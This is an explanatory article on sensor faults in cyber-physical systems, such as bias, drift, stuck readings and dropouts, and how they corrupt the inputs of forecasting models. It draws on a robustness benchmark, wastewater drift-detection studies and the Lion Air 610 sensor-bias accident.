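# Sensor faults in cyber-physical systems and their use as stress tests for forecasting models

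## From physical quantity to forecast: where a sensor fault enters

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that sensors measure and computers monitor or control. Examples include wind turbines, chemical plants, power grids, cars and networks of air-quality stations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2017 *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that such systems generally have actuators, devices such as valves and heaters that act back on the process, and that much of what the systems do depends on timing.

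A sensor fault is a defect anywhere between the measured quantity and the stored number that makes the record differ from the true value. Many cyber-physical systems pass their records to a forecasting model, a program that has learned from past readings to predict the next hours or days. The model receives information about the process only through those readings, so a thermometer that reads three degrees high can spoil a prediction even though nothing in the plant has changed. Corrupting the model's inputs on purpose is one way to measure how much the predictions suffer. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, applying eight simulated faults to four real datasets covering air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic.

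### One reading on its way to the model

Suppose the liquid in a heated tank is at 60 °C. A sensing element, or transducer, turns that temperature into a voltage. The transducer can wear out, respond too slowly, or respond correctly to something other than the liquid's temperature. *Sensor Network Data Faults and Their Detection Using Bayesian Methods* (Ni, 2008), a dissertation on environmental sensor networks, mentions a deployment whose sensor housings let infrared light through. The sensors reported higher temperatures than expected, probably because direct sunlight warmed them.

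Next, an analog-to-digital converter maps the voltage to one of a fixed set of numbers. If the tank gets hotter than the converter's range allows, the output stays at the highest number. The electronics also need steady power and dry contacts. Ni cites humidity sensors in which rain created an electrical path between the power terminals and produced abnormally large readings.

The measurement must then be transmitted to a database. *Analysis of data quality issues in real-world industrial data* (Hubauer, Lamparter and colleagues, 2013) describes how this works at Siemens, which monitors gas and steam turbines around the world. About 2,000 sensors on a single machine send measurements to a control unit. The control unit passes them to a data collector, which forwards them to a central database. Each of these three links has its own speed and transfer schedule, and a poor connection on any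 of them can distort or lose data. Some turbines are in remote regions with bad connections or none. One of the records is missing a whole week of event messages.

The reading gets a time stamp somewhere along this route. NIST distinguishes latency, the delay between the measurement and the moment when the data become available, from time-stamp accuracy, which concerns the gap between the actual time of an event and its recorded time. A late reading is missing when the forecast is due, whereas one with the wrong time stamp is available but in the wrong row. Hubauer and colleagues found potential causes of both problems: devices with different clock settings, links with different transfer frequencies, and date formats that varied between device types.

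Errors can also enter when data are stored. Logging software often writes a code in place of a measurement. In one humidity record that Ni examined, where raw readings ran near 1,800, −888 meant a communication problem and −999 a problem in the logger. Treating such a code as a measurement creates a very large outlier. The turbine records contain errors whose cause is less obvious. Some thermocouples (temperature sensors made of two joined metals) showed impossible negative temperatures, and two signals were swapped at some point.

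Preprocessing, the last step before the model, can change what a fault looks like. Missing readings are commonly handled by forward fill, which repeats the last reading until a new one arrives. Windmann and colleagues used it on their air-quality and wind-turbine data, where the target series had gaps of up to 24 hours and 13 hours 20 minutes respectively. Forward fill makes a day of missing air-quality readings look like a day on which the air did not change. Averaging also alters faults. Each hourly value in the wind-turbine data is the average of six ten-minute values, so the error from a single outlier shrinks to a sixth of its size but affects the value for the whole hour.

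### What the model receives and what it must predict

The input history is the window of past readings that a forecasting model receives. In the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, it always holds 96 hourly readings from each channel (one recorded series). The forecast horizon is how far ahead the model must predict, which is 6 hours for the air-quality and wind-turbine data and 96 hours for the other two datasets. The forecast target is the set of future values to predict. It can cover a single channel, such as the turbine's power output, or all channels at once, which for the freeway data means 862 road sensors.

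The target is also a recorded value, so it only approximates the physical quantity. Windmann and colleagues leave it unchanged when they corrupt an input history, because otherwise they would change what the model has to predict as well as the information it can use. But forward fill had already supplied 1.34% of the target values in the air-quality test windows and 0.22% in the wind-turbine ones.

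Temperatures, kilowatts and particle concentrations come on different scales, so researchers usually convert them to standardised units. They take the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training data, subtract the mean from every reading and divide by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x-\mu_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}$$

If the tank's temperature has a standard deviation of 4 °C in the training data, a sensor error of 3 °C equals 0.75 standardised units. If a controller keeps the temperature steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the same error equals 6 units. The size of a fault in these units therefore depends on how much the process normally varies as well as on the sensor.

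The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error. For a horizon of $n'$ steps and $m$ target channels, with forecasts $\hat{y}$ and recorded values $y$, it is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n'm}\sum_{t=1}^{n'}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{y}_{t,j}-y_{t,j})^2$$

Because of the square, one error of 2 units counts as much as four errors of 1.

The simplest model worth testing is the last-value forecaster, which predicts that every future value will equal the latest reading: $\hat{y}_{T+h|T}=y_T$ for any number of steps $h$ after time $T$. The textbook page *Some simple forecasting methods* uses it as one of four benchmarks and says it works remarkably well on many economic and financial series. It is also competitive on some sensor data. Windmann and colleagues used validation data to choose between repeating the latest hour and repeating the latest day. Repeating the latest hour did better for air quality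 and wind power, while repeating the latest day did better for the transformer and for traffic, which have strong daily rhythms.

The last-value forecaster also shows how a fault gets into a forecast. If the latest tank reading is three degrees too high, so is the prediction for every hour of the horizon. A fault that ended an hour ago has no effect. A trained model uses many readings and channels, so it may dilute one bad value, but a bad value in any of them can affect its forecast.

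### The measurement equation

A short equation covers a good part of what can go wrong with the value of a reading:

$$r_t = g\,x_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the true value at time $t$, $r_t$ the reading, $g$ the gain, $b$ the offset and $\varepsilon_t$ the noise, a random error that varies between readings. A healthy sensor has a gain of 1, an offset of 0 and a little noise. Ni distinguishes three calibration faults, all departures from this state. In an offset fault, or bias, $b$ is a nonzero constant. In a gain fault, $g$ differs from 1, so a true change of $\Delta$ is recorded as $g\Delta$. In a drift fault, $g$ or $b$ changes slowly over time.

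Gain and offset errors can cancel each other at one temperature. A tank thermometer with a gain of 1.05 and an offset of −3 °C reads 60 °C when the tank is at 60 °C, but it reads 81 °C at 80 °C and 18 °C at 20 °C. A technician who checks it only at the normal operating temperature of 60 °C will find nothing wrong.

Three kinds of fault do not fit the equation, because they break the link between the reading and the present true value:

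- The reading is frozen: $r_t$ repeats an earlier reading while $x_t$ moves on.
- The reading is absent: there is no $r_t$.
- The reading is mistimed: the record shows at time $t$ a value that belongs to some other time.

Sources disagree on whether missing data is a fault. Ni treats it as data that nobody collected, partly because the datasets in the dissertation had no large gaps. Windmann and colleagues include it among their eight scenarios. Including it is more useful for forecasting, since a model has to produce a prediction whether or not a fault caused the gap.

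### Faults, real changes, noise and attacks

If the recorded tank temperature jumps by ten degrees, the sensor may have failed or the tank may have heated up, and the reading alone is not enough to tell which. Ni acknowledges that without an independent measurement of the truth, "fault" can only mean a departure from what someone expected of the process. Expectations differ between quantities. Light can change abruptly when a cloud passes, so a sudden jump in a light record is weak evidence of a fault, but the same jump in soil ammonium concentration is suspicious.

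Other sensors can help detect a fault. When two thermometers that should agree suddenly differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. *Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Reppa, Polycarpou and Panayiotou, 2016) uses relations between different measurements. In the tank, for instance, the heater's power and the flow of liquid together constrain the temperature. The difference between a reading and the value implied by such a relation is called a residual. Reppa and colleagues set thresholds that contain the residual as long as the sensors are healthy, allowing for measurement noise and errors in the model of the process. A residual beyond the threshold signals a fault, but because of these allowances, a small enough fault goes undetected.

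The same reasoning separates ordinary noise from a noise fault. Every sensor has some random error, and a forecasting model trained on real records has already learned to handle the usual amount. Ni calls noise a fault only when the variation is unexpectedly high for that sensor and process.

In a control loop, a sensor fault can cause a real change in the process. Suppose the tank thermometer reads five degrees low and a controller uses it to run the heater. The controller will heat the liquid until the reading looks right, leaving the tank five degrees too hot. Tests that add faults to recorded data cannot reproduce this effect, because the controller never received the false reading when the data were recorded. Windmann and colleagues leave such feedback effects out of their scores because they would need a simulator of the plant to work out what would have happened.

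Deliberate attacks are a separate subject, although an attacker can produce any of the patterns above. Ni assumes that there are no attacks. Windmann and colleagues exclude those in which someone searches for the input change that most degrades a particular model's forecasts. Common sensor faults, such as a corroded contact, are not chosen this way, so a model can withstand them and still be easy to attack.

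### Two ways of sorting faults

Engineers classify sensor faults either by what the data look like or by what caused them. Ni's chapter *Sensor Network Data Fault Types* calls these the data-centric and system-centric views. The data-centric view has four classes, which correspond only loosely to the five in the system-centric view: calibration faults, connection or hardware failures, low battery, an environment beyond the sensing element's range, and clipping, in which the signal hits the limit of the converter.

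| What the data look like | What may have broken, according to Ni |
|---|---|
| Outlier: one isolated value far from the rest | Often unknown; sometimes an error code from the logger |
| Spike: several readings that change much faster than expected | Low battery, connection or other hardware |
| Stuck value: almost no variation for longer than expected | Clipping, low battery, connection or other hardware |
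| High noise: much more variation than expected | Low battery, connection or other hardware, environment out of range |

Low battery appears in three of the four rows, and Ni gives an example for each. At Intel's laboratory in Berkeley, two neighbouring temperature sensors failed at about the same battery voltage. Their readings rose sharply and then stayed at one value for the rest of the deployment. On a lake buoy with an old battery, the recorded temperatures dropped in the hours before the sensors stopped reporting. In a study of cold air flowing down a valley, one sensor became very noisy, probably because of a weak battery, but its readings still followed those of its neighbours. The effect of a failing battery on the data depends on the circuit it powers and on how far the voltage has fallen.

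The same pattern in the data can have several causes. Two light sensors in the Berkeley laboratory levelled off at exactly 1847.36 in the middle of each day. Because both did so, Ni attributed the flat stretches to clipping. Those readings are still informative, since the light must have been at least that strong. A chlorophyll sensor in a lake also went flat for several hours, but a second sensor that normally moved with it kept varying, so Ni judged the flat readings faulty. The table omits calibration faults because they often leave no recognizable pattern. A constant offset in a thermometer, for example, shifts the temperature curve without changing its shape.

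The system view is the one to use for repairs, which have to fix the physical cause of an effect such as high noise. A forecasting model receives only the data, and Windmann and colleagues build their tests on the data view. They argue that different sensors and physical causes produce the same few effects in the data, so common rules for simulating those effects make results comparable across datasets. A description such as "unexpectedly high variation" is enough for an engineer looking at a plot, but a simulation needs a formula with specific values. *Generic Sensor Failure Modeling for Cooperative Systems* (2018) criticises Ni and colleagues for describing fault types in words without defining a general failure model.

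Describing faults by how they look in the data also hides the causes they share. A dying battery can cause a spike and then a stuck value in the same channel, and on one buoy low voltage affected every temperature sensor at once. The benchmark applies its faults one at a time, so it does not test how a model handles one fault followed by another.

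## Bias, gain error and drift

A sensor with a bias, a gain error or a drift still responds to the process. Its readings rise when the true value rises and fall when it falls, but they start from the wrong level or move by the wrong amount. With noise left out, the measurement equation becomes

$$\text{bias: } r_t = x_t + b \qquad \text{gain error: } r_t = g\,x_t \qquad \text{drift: } r_t = x_t + d\,t$$

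As before, $b$ is the offset and $g$ is the gain, while $d$ is how much the offset grows per unit of time. The drift equation covers only the simplest case, in which the offset starts at zero and grows linearly. Real drift can speed up, level off or reverse.

### The same six readings with each fault

Suppose an ammonium sensor in a wastewater tank gives one reading a week, in milligrams per litre (mg/L). The table applies a bias of 0.5, a gain of 1.2 and a drift of 0.2 per week to the same true values.

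| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| With bias | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| With gain error | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| With drift | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

In every faulty row the readings are 0.5 mg/L too high on average, so the faults cannot be distinguished by their average error. The mean squared error is 0.25 for the bias, 0.29 for the gain error and 0.37 for the drift. The drift has the highest value because squaring gives large errors extra weight, and the drifting sensor's error reaches 1.0 mg/L by the end of the series.

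The steps between readings are more informative. The true value rises by 1 twice and then falls by 1 three times. The bias leaves all five steps unchanged. The gain error turns them into rises and falls of 1.2, while the drift adds 0.2 to each, giving rises of 1.2 and falls of 0.8. The gain error and the drift therefore produce identical steps up to week 2, and an engineer with only the readings could not tell the two faults apart until the ammonium began to fall.

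A gain error can also pass for a bias. In standardised units, a reading with a gain error becomes

$$\frac{g\,x_t-\mu}{\sigma} = g\,\tilde{x}_t + (g-1)\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct training data. The first term stretches the curve and the second shifts it by a constant. In the heated tank, kept near 60 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a gain of 1.05 stretches the temperature curve by a barely visible 5% but shifts it by 6 units.

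### Why sensors go wrong slowly

Much drift starts where the sensor touches the process. In a wastewater tank, for example, bacteria and solids settle on the dissolved-oxygen probe, a build-up known as fouling. *Data-Driven Drift Detection in Real Process Tanks* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports that fouling can easily put an optical oxygen sensor off by 1 mg/L within a month. Cleaning removes the deposit, so the error of a well-kept probe grows between cleanings and drops after each one.

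Many ammonium sensors are ion-selective electrodes, which have an additional weakness in their chemically treated membrane. The membrane should respond to only one kind of ion, but Ni describes soil deployments in which such membranes were prone to failure and other ions could interfere with the measurement. In calibration data from two treatment plants, Hansen and colleagues found ammonium and potassium sensors that had drifted by more than 1 mg/L, a large error for a plant whose outgoing water usually contains less than 3 mg/L of ammonium. Drift also depends on the composition of the wastewater, so an ammonium sensor may drift sooner in one plant than in another.

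Outdoor air-pollution sensors are made with cheap components and exposed to the weather. In *CurrentSense*, Marathe, Nambi and colleagues attribute a significant fraction of these sensors' faults to drift and outright failure in the sensing component. If that component loses sensitivity with age, the gain falls and the sensor understates high pollution levels by more than low ones. A falling battery voltage can also upset the calibration and make a sensor drift.

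A bias can be present from a sensor's first reading. For example, a technician may set the zero point wrongly or mount a part at the wrong angle, so that every reading is off by the same amount.

### When an old drift looks like a bias

A sensor that drifts by 0.5 units a month is 6 units off after a year. A forecasting model with an input history of 96 hours receives only four days of readings at a time. Over the last four days of the year, the error grows by $0.5 \times 4/30 \approx 0.07$ units, from about 5.93 to 6.00. Ordinary noise and the daily cycle would hide this change, so the drift would look like a constant offset.

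If a drift starts at zero and grows steadily for a time $t$, a fraction $L/t$ of the total error accumulates within the latest window of length $L$. After a year, a four-day window accounts for about 1% of the error. In the first four days of the drift, the window contains all of the error, but this is at most 0.07 units, which is probably too small to matter. A drift this slow therefore never gives the model a noticeable slope. The sensor would have to drift by 7.5 units a month to add one unit in four days. The benchmark by Windmann and colleagues has a scenario named "Drift" that adds a constant offset to the input history. The name is misleading, but a constant offset is a fair simplification of a slow drift that began long ago.

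What the model learned from matters as well. If a sensor had the same bias $b$ throughout the training period and still has it, standardisation removes it:

$$\frac{(x_t+b)-(\mu+b)}{\sigma}=\tilde{x}_t$$

A constant positive gain cancels in the same way. The model learns to forecast the sensor's readings, error included, so its measured accuracy does not suffer. Problems arise when the bias or gain changes after training. Drift changes them gradually, and a repair can change them all at once. If a model was trained on readings that were 6 units too high, correctly recalibrating the sensor has the same effect on its inputs as introducing a bias of 6 units in the other direction.

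### How engineers find such faults

A slow rise in recorded ammonium is as ambiguous as a sudden jump in temperature: the sensor may have drifted, or a new factory may have started discharging into the sewer. Write the reading as $r_t=x_t+b_t$, with an offset that can change over time. Adding any slow curve $c_t$ to the true value and subtracting it from the offset leaves the reading unchanged:

$$r_t=(x_t+c_t)+(b_t-c_t)$$

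Analysis of a single channel cannot distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in the process unless it assumes something about how the process behaves. Every practical method therefore uses outside information. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, consider telling sensor faults from machine faults the most significant challenge in the field.

Recalibration is the most direct way to measure a sensor's error. Staff compare the sensor with a reference, such as a laboratory analysis of a water sample, and adjust the sensor if the difference is too large. How much error to accept is a practical decision. The plants that Hansen and colleagues studied accepted an error of 0.5 mg/L in ammonium sensors and 1 mg/L in nitrate sensors. Recalibration shows the error only on the days when someone checks. At the two plants with a log, there were three or four laboratory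 measurements per tank in about four months.

**Redundant sensors** allow a continuous check. If two sensors measure the same quantity, the true value drops out of the difference between them:

$$r^{(1)}_t-r^{(2)}_t=b^{(1)}_t-b^{(2)}_t$$

When two sensors measure the same quantity, drift in one changes the difference between their readings, while a real change in the process does not. A third sensor can then indicate which of the two is wrong. Jombo and colleagues list the drawbacks as higher costs, more hardware and more complex control. The method also misses equal drifts in both sensors, because they cancel out. Two probes in the same tank sit in the same dirty water, and Hansen and colleagues point out that fouling affects both.

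The extra sensors do not have to measure the same thing. Ni shows carbon dioxide readings from three depths in the soil. For most of the record, the sensor at 16 cm gave values quite unlike those from 2 cm and 8 cm, and its offset changed over time. But it recorded a spike that also appeared at the other depths, and it eventually returned to normal. A calibration fault explains this well, but it is inferred from the soil behavior expected from the other two sensors' readings, since nobody had an independent measurement at 16 cm.

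**Comparison with a model's estimate** replaces the extra sensor with a calculation, as in the residual check on the heated tank. Engineers sometimes run several such models, each sensitive to a different set of faults, to narrow down which fault has occurred.

An ordinary forecasting model is a poor choice for this job if it uses the sensor's own latest reading. The last-value forecaster shows why. It predicts $r_{t-1}$ for time $t$, so the difference between reading and prediction is

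$$r_t-r_{t-1}=(x_t-x_{t-1})+(b_t-b_{t-1})$$

Differencing consecutive readings removes a constant bias completely. With hourly readings, a drift of 0.5 units a month adds about 0.0007 units to each difference. Working with real data, Hansen and colleagues had to exclude the previous measurement from their model's inputs because it already contained most of the drift, and the model would have predicted the faulty reading. Accurate one-step-ahead forecasts are therefore not evidence that a sensor is healthy.

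Marathe and colleagues detect faults by measuring the electrical characteristics of the sensor's hardware instead of analysing its readings. These characteristics differ between working, drifted and broken sensors. They evaluated the method in the laboratory and in the field, with 51 sensors in several cities over eight months. It reached an F1 score of 98% (a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms) and compensated for 86% of the drift error. The method avoids the ambiguity of a single channel, but the electrical measurement has to be built into the device, so it cannot be applied to an archive of old readings.

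### Drift in working treatment plants

Hansen and colleagues wanted to find out whether drift detectors from academic papers would work on the data that treatment plants ordinarily keep. Most of the papers they reviewed used simulated data or data from unusually well-monitored plants. In these studies, the researchers generally knew where the faults were, often because they had added them.

In one of the reviewed studies, Baklouti and colleagues added a bias of 2 mg/L and a drift with a slope of 0.005 to oxygen readings. They used 700 data points but did not state the time between them, so the speed of the drift is unknown. If the slope means 0.005 mg/L per point, the drift reaches 3.5 mg/L by the end. That would take less than twelve hours at one point a minute, or almost two years at one point a day. A fouled probe that drifts by 1 mg/L a month would take three and a half months to drift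 that far. The simulated drift could be some 200 times too fast or about seven times too slow to match such a probe.

For their own test, Hansen and colleagues took minute-by-minute data from five tanks at three plants, covering between seven and fifteen months. They first tried to label the drift by hand in the tank where it was easiest to see, but could not do so reliably. When an ammonium sensor drifted, operators sometimes changed the set point, the level the control system aims for, instead of recalibrating the sensor. This solved the immediate problem but made the faulty readings look normal, and the changes never appeared in the logs.

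The team next tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained it on the first 80% of the daily averages and tested it on the rest. It performed poorly, mainly because the control settings varied so much. They settled on a simpler method, the local outlier factor, which scores how far a day lies from the days most similar to it. They compared each day with its 20 nearest neighbours among the previous 99 days and raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.

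The published lists contain 77 alarms for the five tanks. The team attributed only seven mainly to sensor drift or the excess aeration that can accompany it. Six of those came from a single tank, and all seven came from the one plant without a calibration log. The team recognised them by their pattern in the data and had no laboratory measurements to confirm them. Most of the other alarms reflected high flow or high concentrations, which are real events in the plants.

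Comparing tanks helped somewhat, because heavy rain reaches both tanks of a plant at once, whereas a drifting sensor usually affects only one. When the team discarded alarms that occurred in both tanks of that plant, the share of alarms due to drift rose from 21% to 56% in one tank and from 4% to 17% in the other.

Detection also depended on the direction of the drift. Every drift that the method caught was an ammonium sensor reading too high. It generally missed sensors that read too low, although a manual review found signs of them among the nitrate sensors. A well-run plant should produce low concentrations, so a sensor that reads too low can look like good performance, and its readings can fall only so far before they reach zero. Drift also tended to become harder to detect the longer it lasted, because after some weeks it filled much of the 99-day comparison period and later faulty days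 no longer stood out.

Drift in these plants differed in both size and development from the drift usually simulated in academic studies, which starts at a known moment in a clean record and grows undisturbed. The plants had no clean record to start from. Staff tolerated small errors and adjusted the controls to compensate for larger ones, and the control loops reacted to the false readings in a way that made them look more normal.

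Hansen and colleagues cite a more successful case, by Cecconi and Rosso, which used over a year of data from a real plant. Staff there cleaned the sensors every week and recalibrated them if they differed from the reference by more than 15%. A neural network then detected faults that the researchers had added to the real data. Hansen and colleagues doubt that many plants could follow this example, because a plant would need months of systematic checks, preferably a year, and would have to start again after every major change. They add that a plant disciplined enough to do this might already have its drift under control.

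### Lion Air 610

People have weeks to notice the error in a drifting sensor, but a calibration mistake can cause harm within a day of installation. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to a summary by Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). The official inquiry by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019) found that the left angle-of-attack sensor had a bias of 21°.

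The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose. Each sensor had a small vane that turned with the airflow and two resolvers, which converted the vane's angle into electrical signals.

Engineers in Denpasar had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash, after repeated failures of the captain's speed and altitude displays. A later examination of the old sensor found an intermittent break in the wiring of one resolver. The aircraft's electronics monitored those circuits, and maintenance checks had reported a failed angle-of-attack signal. The replacement had no such electrical fault, but its zero point was wrong. The built-in test after installation showed no current faults, and the engineers were unaware of the error.

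KNKT concluded that the bias most likely arose at a repair shop in Florida, which had replaced the vane in 2017. The shop's instrument for reading the resolver angles had a "relative" setting that subtracts a stored offset from every measurement. Using an arbitrary offset of 25°, investigators showed that calibrating a sensor with this setting on can put the same offset into both resolvers, and the sensor then still passes the repair tests. Comparing the two resolvers would not have exposed the error either, because they would have agreed, as two equally fouled probes do.

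A manual check in Denpasar should have caught the fault. In this check, an engineer moves the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and reads the angle at each. When investigators tried this on another aircraft with a sensor deliberately set about 33° off, the middle position gave −31.9°, far outside the permitted ±5°. The engineer in Denpasar used this method but did not record the angles.

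During the accident flight, the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21° from the take-off run until the recording ended, with the left showing 18° and the right −3° at one point. The aircraft also used these angles to correct its speed and altitude readings, so the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet when the first officer's showed 570. More seriously, MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is high, relied on a single sensor and activated repeatedly on its false reading. The captain countered it many times, but after he handed over control the corrections became too small, and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

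The bias started this sequence but did not make the crash inevitable. On the previous flight, with the same sensor, another crew stopped the activations by switching off the tail's electric trim, and landed safely. KNKT also criticised the design and certification of MCAS, its absence from the pilots' manuals and training, and an incomplete defect report after the earlier flight. Boeing has since changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, which does not require identifying the faulty one.

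## Stuck values, dropout and missing data

A stuck value is a reading that stays the same while the true value changes, and a dropout is a period in which no reading arrives. In both cases the sensor stops tracking the process, whereas a sensor with a bias or a drift still follows it.

Jombo and colleagues define a stuck fault slightly more broadly, as an unresponsive sensor fixed at a particular value. That value need not be the last correct reading. A sensor with a seized mechanism usually stays at its last reading, but one with failed electronics may read zero or the end of its range.

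### A tank that keeps filling

Suppose a pump is filling a tank and a sensor records the level once an hour, in metres. The fault lasts from hour 2 to hour 4. The last three rows show how data-preparation software can handle the dropout.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Stuck value | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
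| Dropout | 4.0 | 4.6 | – | – | – | 6.6 |
| Dropout, forward fill | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Dropout, interpolation | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Dropout, mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stuck reading is too low by 0.4 metres at first, then by 1.1 and 1.6. When the sensor comes free at hour 5, the record jumps by 2.0 metres, although the tank gained only 0.4 in that hour. Someone who examines the record later can see both the flat stretch and the jump, but at hour 4 only the flat stretch is visible. A last-value forecaster would then predict 4.6 metres for hour 5 and miss by 2.0. With a working sensor it would miss by 0.4, so the fault makes the squared error 25 times as large.

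### Why readings freeze or vanish

Many stuck values originate in a sensor's moving parts. One common tank gauge raises and lowers a displacer, a body on a wire, to keep it at the liquid's surface. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that worn or misaligned gears can make such a gauge stiff or erratic, and that the wire can wind incorrectly onto its drum. A simple float can seize on its guide, and ice can lock the vane of an angle-of-attack sensor.

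Software can freeze a reading too. Typically, one program writes the latest measurement into a buffer, a small area of memory, and another copies the buffer into the database every minute. If the first program crashes, the second keeps storing the old number with new time stamps. The sensor still works, and restarting the software fixes the fault.

Dropouts have more to do with power and communication. Teh, Kempa-Liehr and Wang, in *Sensor data quality*, trace lost data to congested and unstable wireless links. A sensor could resend a lost packet, but they consider this a poor remedy for battery-powered networks because it uses scarce energy and delays decisions. If the battery runs flat, the sensor stops reporting altogether. Maintenance also causes gaps when staff remove a probe for cleaning or shut down a whole plant, which interrupts hundreds of channels at once.

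### What forward fill hides

At hour 2 in the example, no reading arrives and the database has an empty cell. The preparation script copies 4.6 from hour 1 into the cell, and it fills hours 3 and 4 the same way. The forecasting model then receives four equal readings in a row, just as it would from a stuck sensor, so the two rows in the table are identical.

Before the fill, the database showed that three readings were absent. If the script does not pass that on, the model cannot give those hours less weight. An engineer who sees only the filled record cannot decide whether to inspect the gauge or the radio link.

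Filling can also distort the measured accuracy. Suppose a forecast made at hour 1 repeats the latest reading for hours 2 to 4. Its error against the filled record is zero, although the level in the tank rose by 1.6 metres. In a record with many gaps, this scoring favours models that predict no change.

How bad the copied value is depends on how quickly the process loses its resemblance to its own past. Let the process have a constant mean, a constant variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho_k$ between values $k$ hours apart. The expected squared error of a copy that is $k$ hours old is

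$$E\big[(x_{t-k}-x_t)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho_k)$$

Filling the empty cell with the long-run mean instead would give an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, so forward fill is the better guess only while $\rho_k$ is above 0.5. For a quantity that follows a perfect daily sine wave, $\rho_{12}$ is −1, so a value copied from twelve hours earlier has an expected squared error of $4\sigma^2$. The error returns to zero when the copied value is 24 hours old.

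### Interpolation and masks

Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the last reading before the gap, at time $a$, and the first one after it, at time $b$:

$$\hat{r}_t = r_a + \frac{t-a}{b-a}\,(r_b-r_a)$$

In the tank example, interpolation is never off by more than 0.1 metres, but it needs the reading from hour 5. In live use, a gap that extends to the present has no later reading, so interpolation is impossible when the missing values matter most.

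Old records do include the later reading, so interpolating a whole record before a test can give the model information about the values it must predict. Suppose a model at hour 3 must predict hour 5, and its interpolated history ends with 5.1 and 5.6. A model that continues the line predicts 6.6, which is correct. It succeeds because the interpolated values were calculated using the later reading, which would not yet be available in the plant.

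A mask keeps the filled-in values and adds a second series, with a 1 where a reading arrived and a 0 where none did. The model still needs a number for each empty hour, since most networks cannot calculate with a blank, but the 0 marks that number as a placeholder. Some designs also supply the time since the last real reading, which here would be 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0. The model can then distinguish a placeholder one hour after the last reading from one a day after it.

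Adding a mask for each of the 862 road sensors in the traffic data would double the model's input series to 1,724. The training data must also contain gaps, because if every reading arrived, the mask would always be 1 and the model couldn't learn what a 0 means. A mask doesn't help with a stuck sensor either, because the readings still arrive and the mask stays at 1 unless someone detects the freeze and marks it.

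For live forecasting, forward fill with a mask seems the most sensible default. It uses only information available at the time, and the mask distinguishes a network failure from a steady process. Interpolation is more useful for repairing old records that won't be used to test forecasts.

### When a flat record is correct

Some flat stretches need no repair. A control valve may stay 40% open all day because the controller sent no command to move it, and a cleaning script that deletes every long flat stretch would delete these correct readings too. A healthy position sensor often flickers slightly in its last digit, so long runs of identical readings are suspicious, but filtering and rounding can also remove the flicker. A command to move the valve is a better test. If the controller orders 50% and the reading stays at 40%, either the valve has jammed or the sensor is stuck, and the flow through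 the pipe can show which.

**Coarse sensors** produce flat stretches even while the process is changing. If a thermometer records in steps of 0.5 °C and the tank warms by 0.1 °C an hour, each reading repeats for about five hours. In general, the repetition lasts for the step size divided by the rate of change. Unlike the error of a stuck sensor, the rounding error is limited, here to 0.25 °C, but an alarm for two hours of identical readings would still go off constantly.

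**Archives that store only changes** cause the opposite confusion, because they have gaps where nothing went wrong. Many plant databases save space by storing a reading only if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, called the deadband. With a deadband of 0.5 °C, an archive might contain 60.0 °C at 08:00 and 62.0 °C at 14:00, with nothing in between. If the sensor was working, every reading between those times was within 0.5 °C of 60.0 °C. Forward fill is then nearly exact, while interpolation produces a steady rise that never happened, passing 61.0 °C at 11:00. If the connection failed at 08:00 and came back at 14:00, the archive contains the same two rows, but the steady rise is a reasonable guess.

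The right way to fill a gap depends on its cause, which cannot be determined from two archived rows alone. A simple remedy is to store a reading every hour even if the value has not changed, so that any gap longer than an hour must be a dropout.

### Gaps that depend on the process

If a network loses packets at random, the lost readings are on average like the ones that arrived, so the remaining readings still give roughly the right mean and standard deviation. A sensor that shuts down when it overheats is a harder case because only the hottest hours are missing. Statisticians call missingness informative when, as here, the chance that a reading is absent depends on the process being measured.

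The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a temperature with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Measure it in true standard deviations from the true mean, and let the sensor fail whenever $x$ is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. With $\varphi$ for the height of the bell curve and $\Phi$ for the share of values below a point,

$$E[x \mid x\le 1] = -\frac{\varphi(1)}{\Phi(1)} \approx -0.29 \qquad E[x \mid x>1] = \frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53$$

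The recorded mean is 0.29 standard deviations too low and the recorded standard deviation is about 21% too small, so standardising the data with these figures distorts the scale. Forward fill makes this worse by filling the missing hours, whose true average is 1.53, with values of at most 1. A test that scores only recorded hours excludes every hot hour, so a model can look accurate without having forecast one.

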